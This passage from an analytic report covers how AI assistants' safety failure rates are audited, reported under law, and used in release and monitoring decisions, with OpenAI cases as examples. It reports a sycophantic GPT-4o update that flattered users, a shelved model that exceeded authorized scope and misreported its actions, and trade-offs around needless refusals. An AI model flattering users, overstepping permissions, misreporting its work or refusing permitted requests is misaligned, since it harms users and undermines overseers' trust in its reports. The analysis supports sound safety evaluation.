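More promisingly, both OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to employees'. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research,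 Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Such evaluators could check every row of the checklist. They could draw their own sample, have their own clinicians grade it, and see which results the company left out. But METR and Apollo are best known for studying dangerous capabilities and deception, not conversations with people in distress, and they lack a bank examiner's legal powers. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation may also hesitate to publish findings that would end its access.

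### What auditors of social media checked

Social media companies have already faced many of these problems. Facebook began publishing prevalence estimates in 2018. For the third quarter of 2020, it estimated that people saw hate speech in 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views of content. YouTube followed in April 2021 with its violative view rate, which it first put at 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views. Both companies' figures have a fairly clear denominator and sampling method. YouTube also warned that its rate may rise temporarily after it adds a new rule, just as an assistant's failure rate can change when its developer changes the definition of failure.

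Meta, Facebook's owner, then hired the accounting firm EY to audit its figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded in May 2022 that Meta had calculated the figures according to its stated criteria and that they were fairly stated in all material respects. The audit makes invented figures or sloppy arithmetic unlikely. But Meta set the criteria itself, and did not ask EY to assess whether its definition of hate speech was sensible or whether prevalence was the right thing to measure.

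Critics objected mainly to what the figures left out. Facebook had advertised that its software found about 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. Internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen released in 2021 contained an estimate that the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the site. Both numbers can be true because the first is a share of the hate speech Facebook removed and the second is a share of all hate speech on the site. Facebook replied that prevalence was the better measure because it counts what people see.

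Prevalence, measured per view, can be tiny even when the share of users harmed is alarming, particularly when some of the harm comes from messages that break no written rule. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, told the US Senate in 2023 about an internal survey of Instagram users in which about one in eight of those aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances within the past week. Meta answered that surveys and prevalence measure different things, which is true and is a good reason to publish both. An assistant's developer could likewise ask a random sample of users whether a reply had upset or endangered them.

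The European Union's Digital Services Act now makes such audits compulsory for platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as very large, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year, and the first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors mostly check whether a company meets its legal duties, such as assessing risks and handling complaints, and they don't certify how much harmful content remains. Because the law sets few numerical standards, auditors had to rely partly on benchmarks that the companies helped define. EY, which audited Meta, also declined to reach a conclusion on several duties that the Commission was already investigating.

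OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold. But an audit of this kind could confirm that OpenAI has a process for assessing risks to teenagers without showing how often ChatGPT fails them.

### What the law requires developers to report

Several laws now require figures or incident reports from at least some AI developers.

| Law | When it applies | What the developer must report |
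|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | Safety duties since January 1, 2026; yearly reports from July 1, 2027 | How many times it referred users to crisis services in the previous year, and its procedures for suicidal users |
| Washington and Oregon laws on companion chatbots | From January 1, 2027 | The number of crisis referrals, much as in California |
| California SB 53, on the largest models | Since January 1, 2026 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
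| New York's RAISE Act, on the largest models | From January 1, 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, on models with systemic risk | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Serious incidents, which under the voluntary code include a death that the model may have led to, within 10 days |
| EU Digital Services Act | Since February 2024 for most online services | Indicators of the accuracy and error rate of automated content moderation |

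None of these laws requires developers to report how often an assistant gives failing responses. The Digital Services Act comes closest, but the error rate it requires is for software that moderates users' posts.

US law also requires online services to report sexual abuse material involving children to a national clearinghouse. OpenAI publishes the number of reports it makes, but explains that several can concern the same user or the same piece of content, so the count can't be turned into a share of users.

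California's SB 243 is the most relevant to the example assistant, because its definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough that many general-purpose assistants probably qualify. Suppose the developer's standard calls for a crisis line in all 260 million of its yearly responses about suicide or self-harm, and the assistant omits it 231,400 times. The developer would report about 259.8 million referrals. If a bad update made the omissions ten times as common, the total would fall by less than 1%, which growth in the number of users would easily hide. A developer whose assistant showed the crisis line to everyone, whatever they asked about, would report the most referrals. The count would be informative only if the state also asked how many responses should have included a referral, and had someone other than the developer check a sample of them.

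## Deciding on release and responding when a limit is passed

A developer needs a rule for deciding whether a model's failure rate is low enough for release. Two reasonable rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same test results.

### Three release rules

Suppose the example developer tests a new model on 50,000 independent conversations about suicide or self-harm and grades one response from each. The developer's limit for minor failures, such as leaving out a crisis line, is 1 in 1,000, or 50 failures in a test of this size.

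The loosest rule is to release the model if its measured failure rate is below the limit, which allows up to 49 failures. A stricter rule requires the 95% upper confidence bound to be below the limit, which allows up to 38. A third rule compares the new model with the old one on an equally large test instead of using the limit. The new model passes if the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no more than a fixed margin above the old one's, here 0.2 per 1,000, or 10 failures in 50,000.

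| Old model's failures | New model's failures | Upper bound for the new model | Measured rate below limit | Upper bound below limit | No worse than the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 45 | 58 | Release | Withhold | Release |
| 70 | 60 | 74 | Withhold | Withhold | Release |
| 20 | 36 | 48 | Release | Release | Withhold |

The first rule resolves uncertainty in the model's favor, so a model exactly at the limit would pass 48% of the time. The second rule requires the developer to show that the model's failure rate is below the limit, and it rejects many models that meet the limit. A model whose true rate is 20% below the limit would fail the test 58% of the time, though it would pass about 90% of the time if the developer ran 200,000 conversations.

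In the second row, the "no worse" rule allows the release of a model that is probably over the limit. I think the developer should release it, because withholding it leaves users with a model that is probably worse, but should keep treating the limit as broken. In the third row, the new model is within the limit but fails almost twice as often as the old one, so the developer should have to show what users get in return.

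### How the rate creeps up

A well-known weakness of a "no worse" rule is that small declines can add up. Drug researchers call this *biocreep* when it happens over a series of trials. Suppose the example assistant starts at 0.5 failures per 1,000 and the true rate rises by 0.1 with each new model. Each model can pass a large enough test that allows a margin of 0.2, yet the fifth new model is at the limit and the sixth is over it.

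OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, uses a looser comparison, calling two models comparable if the difference between them is not statistically significant. This makes it easier to pass with a small test, which rarely finds a significant difference. Even with 50,000 conversations per model, the test would miss a 20% rise from 0.5 per 1,000 about five times in six. Four such rises in a row would double the rate and take it past the limit, with about a 40% chance that none of them would be significant.

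The same card contains a possible example in its results on hard prompts about sexual content involving minors. The original GPT-5.5 Instant gave unsafe responses 17.1% of the time. The May update cut this to 0.9%, but the rate was 6.1% after the June update and 7.8% for August's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared Sol only with the June version and found no significant difference. Some of these changes may be noise, but Sol would have looked much worse compared with the May version.

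The remedy is to compare every new model with both its predecessor and a fixed reference version, and also to apply the limit.

### Needless refusals

A *needless refusal* is a response that turns down a request the developer's standard allows. Tighter limits on failures tend to produce more needless refusals. To see why, suppose the checker from the liability calculation scores each draft reply for risk and replaces any that score above a threshold with a short message and a crisis line. The percentages behind this table are invented.

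| Threshold | Failures that reach users each week | Acceptable replies replaced each week | Extra acceptable replies lost per extra failure stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 5,000 | 0 | – |
| High | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Medium | 1,000 | 50,000 | 30 |
| Low | 250 | 500,000 | 600 |

Each step down in threshold stops fewer additional failures and loses more good replies. In the earlier Hand formula example, a failing response had an expected cost of $100 and a lost helpful reply cost $5, so stopping one failure justifies losing up to 20 helpful replies. By that measure, the high threshold is worthwhile and the medium one is not. A developer that must use the low threshold to meet its limit loses 600 good replies for each extra failure it stops.

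A better model or checker can improve both numbers at once, which economists call a *Pareto improvement*. OpenAI reports one for GPT-6 Astra, which handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. The results for biology are less clear-cut.

| Model | Unsafe responses to the most dangerous biology requests | Harmless biology requests refused |
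|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2% | 3.6% |

Astra did better than GPT-5.5 on both measures. It was also safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but made twice as many needless refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a similar trade-off when it tested the models with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while needless refusals rose from 1% to 4.7%. That trade-off may well be good for biological weapons, but it would be worse for suicide, where the person turned away may be in danger. OpenAI cautioned that some of the higher jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, its smallest GPT-6 model, may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

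### When a weekly count should raise an alarm

Suppose that after release the example developer samples 50,000 conversations about suicide or self-harm every week and has people grade one response from each. This would take about 20 full-time graders. An assistant at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would average 50 failures a week, but the count would often be at least seven higher or lower by chance.

An alarm at 51 would therefore go off in almost half of all weeks, and people would soon ignore it. The usual approach is to pick a count that an assistant at the limit would reach less than 5% of the time, which here is 63. The developer runs the test 52 times a year, so even this threshold gives about two false alarms a year.

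| Alarm rule | False alarms if the rate is exactly at the limit | Average wait if the rate rises to 1.2 per 1,000 | Average wait if it rises to 1.5 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 failures in a week | 24 a year | 1.1 weeks | 1 week |
| 63 failures in a week | 2.2 a year | 2.7 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 66 failures in a week | 0.9 a year | 4.2 weeks | 1.2 weeks |
| 71 failures in a week | 1 every 6 or 7 years | 11 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
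| Running total of 25 | About 1 every 9 years | 5.6 weeks | 1.8 weeks |

An assistant well below the limit sets off far fewer false alarms. At 0.8 failures per 1,000, it would reach 63 failures about once in 40 years.

The last row shows a *sequential test*, which adds up evidence from week to week. The developer subtracts 55 from each week's count, adds the result to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. They use 55 because it is halfway between the 50 failures expected at the limit and the 60 expected at 1.2 per 1,000. Counts of 62, 64 and 66 in successive weeks would bring the total to 27 and raise the alarm, although none of them reaches 71. Compared with the alarm at 71, the running total gives fewer false alarms and detects a small, lasting rise in half the time, but it is slightly slower to detect a large one.

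Another sequential test can keep the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm below 5%. Each week the developer multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by the likelihood ratio between 60 and 50 expected failures. This ratio is 1.2ˣ × e⁻¹⁰, where *x* is that week's count. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20, which takes about four weeks if the rate is 1.2 per 1,000 from the first week. But the score never resets, so good weeks lower it and delay a later alarm. After half a year at the example assistant's present rate of minor failures, a rise to 1.2 per 1,000 would take about a year to detect. The test therefore suits the first weeks after a release better than permanent monitoring.

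All these numbers hold only if failures are independent and graders are consistent. Real counts vary more, so the developer should check the thresholds against its own counts from past weeks. After an alarm, it should first check that neither the sample nor the grading has changed.

Critical failures need a different rule because their limit is 1 in 10 million. If an assistant is exactly at that limit, a year of these audits has a 23% chance of finding at least one critical failure and a 3% chance of finding two or more. One is enough to start an investigation, and a second within a year is strong evidence that the assistant is over the limit.

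A weekly audit is also far too slow to catch a sudden breakdown. If a faulty update made the example assistant fail on every message about suicide, it would produce about 30,000 failures an hour. The automated grader is too inaccurate to measure a low failure rate, but it would detect this breakdown easily because its flags would jump from about 57 an hour to 27,000.

### What to do after an alarm

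The developer should decide before release which response each alarm calls for and who can order it. Otherwise the people who want to keep the new model will argue about the threshold while the failure rate is already above it. The responses below are listed from mildest to most drastic, except notification, which comes last because it can accompany any of the others.

| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
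|---|---|---|
| Route affected conversations to a safer model | The failures concern a subject that software can recognize | It misses conversations that the software does not recognize |
| Restrict a feature or an age group | The failures cluster in, say, very long conversations or among teenagers | Many people lose something that worked for them |
| Roll back to the previous model | The failures are widespread, or nobody knows the cause | The old model's own failures return |
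| Notify regulators, and users where possible | People have already received dangerous responses | A clumsy message could distress someone at risk |

A rollback works only if the developer has kept the old model ready to run. It can also take time, and if it took a day during the breakdown described above, users would receive about 714,000 failing responses. Routing the affected conversations elsewhere within an hour would cut that to about 30,000, so the developer should usually start with this partial fix and then roll back. The CDC similarly asked doctors to stop using RotaShield before the manufacturer withdrew it.

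### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI followed that order when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the model's behavior was clearly a problem. The company changed the model's standing instructions late that night, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

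OpenAI released the update because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers thought that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call". None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts this with the company's public promises of rigorous measurement and concludes that the release was premature.

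None of the three release rules would have stopped this update, because they all need a measured failure rate and nobody was measuring this failure. The user trial may even have made the update look better than it was, since people often like being flattered. OpenAI thinks part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It has since committed to blocking a release over behavior problems, even when the only evidence is testers' judgment and the numbers look good. This commitment is vaguer than a numerical limit, but it covers failures for which no one has written a test.

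### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September 2026

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release its next major model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had been due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex from October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope that users had authorized, and the other tested how it reported the actions it had taken.

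These grounds are of the "no worse than the old model" kind. They made the decision easier because GPT-6 Astra was already in service, so users only went without an improvement. The delay was also short. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seven weeks later, on November 17.

### GPT-6 Luna, released in October 2026

Nine days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for two models it released despite lower scores on several safety tests. GPT-6 Luna replaced GPT-5.6 Luna as the default model for free ChatGPT users.

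The largest drop was on a test of whether the model encourages users under 18 to depend on it emotionally. Luna's score fell from 0.927 to 0.734, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), so its failure rate rose from 7% to 27%. Luna also did significantly worse on under-18 sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and activities. GPT-5.6 Luna had scored 0.984 on under-18 sexual content in August. In the tests for users of all ages, Luna's failure rate rose from 7% to 10% for self-harm and from 3% to 10% for sexual content.

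OpenAI's explanation, according to 华尔街见闻, is that the new models are more willing to answer informational questions on sensitive subjects. Human reviewers found that most of the rule-breaking responses were of low severity, and a separate classifier blocks some content for minors. As in OpenAI's other system cards, the scores come from deliberately hard prompts, not ordinary use. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* reports that the new models improved in other areas. For example, they resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Luna got around restrictions in 15.9% of one set of tests, down from 27% for its predecessor.

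OpenAI had made a similar choice in August. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in difficult simulated conversations about self-harm tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9% of responses, but OpenAI released it because trials with real users showed no increase in bad responses. Real use is better evidence in principle, provided the trial was big enough. At the rate OpenAI's graders found for GPT-5.4, a trial with a million responses from each model would include about 37 unsafe responses about self-harm per model. That would be enough to detect a tripling, but probably not a 25% rise.

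The two autumn decisions may be consistent. An agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports what it did can cause damage that is hard to undo, whereas a filter can catch an explicit reply before a teenager sees it. The filter is a much weaker answer to the drop in the emotional reliance score, because dependence can build up over weeks of replies that each look harmless. A greater willingness to answer informational questions doesn't obviously explain that drop. To justify the release on emotional reliance, OpenAI would need to show how often Luna encouraged dependence among real teenagers, with every safeguard on, compared with the model it replaced.
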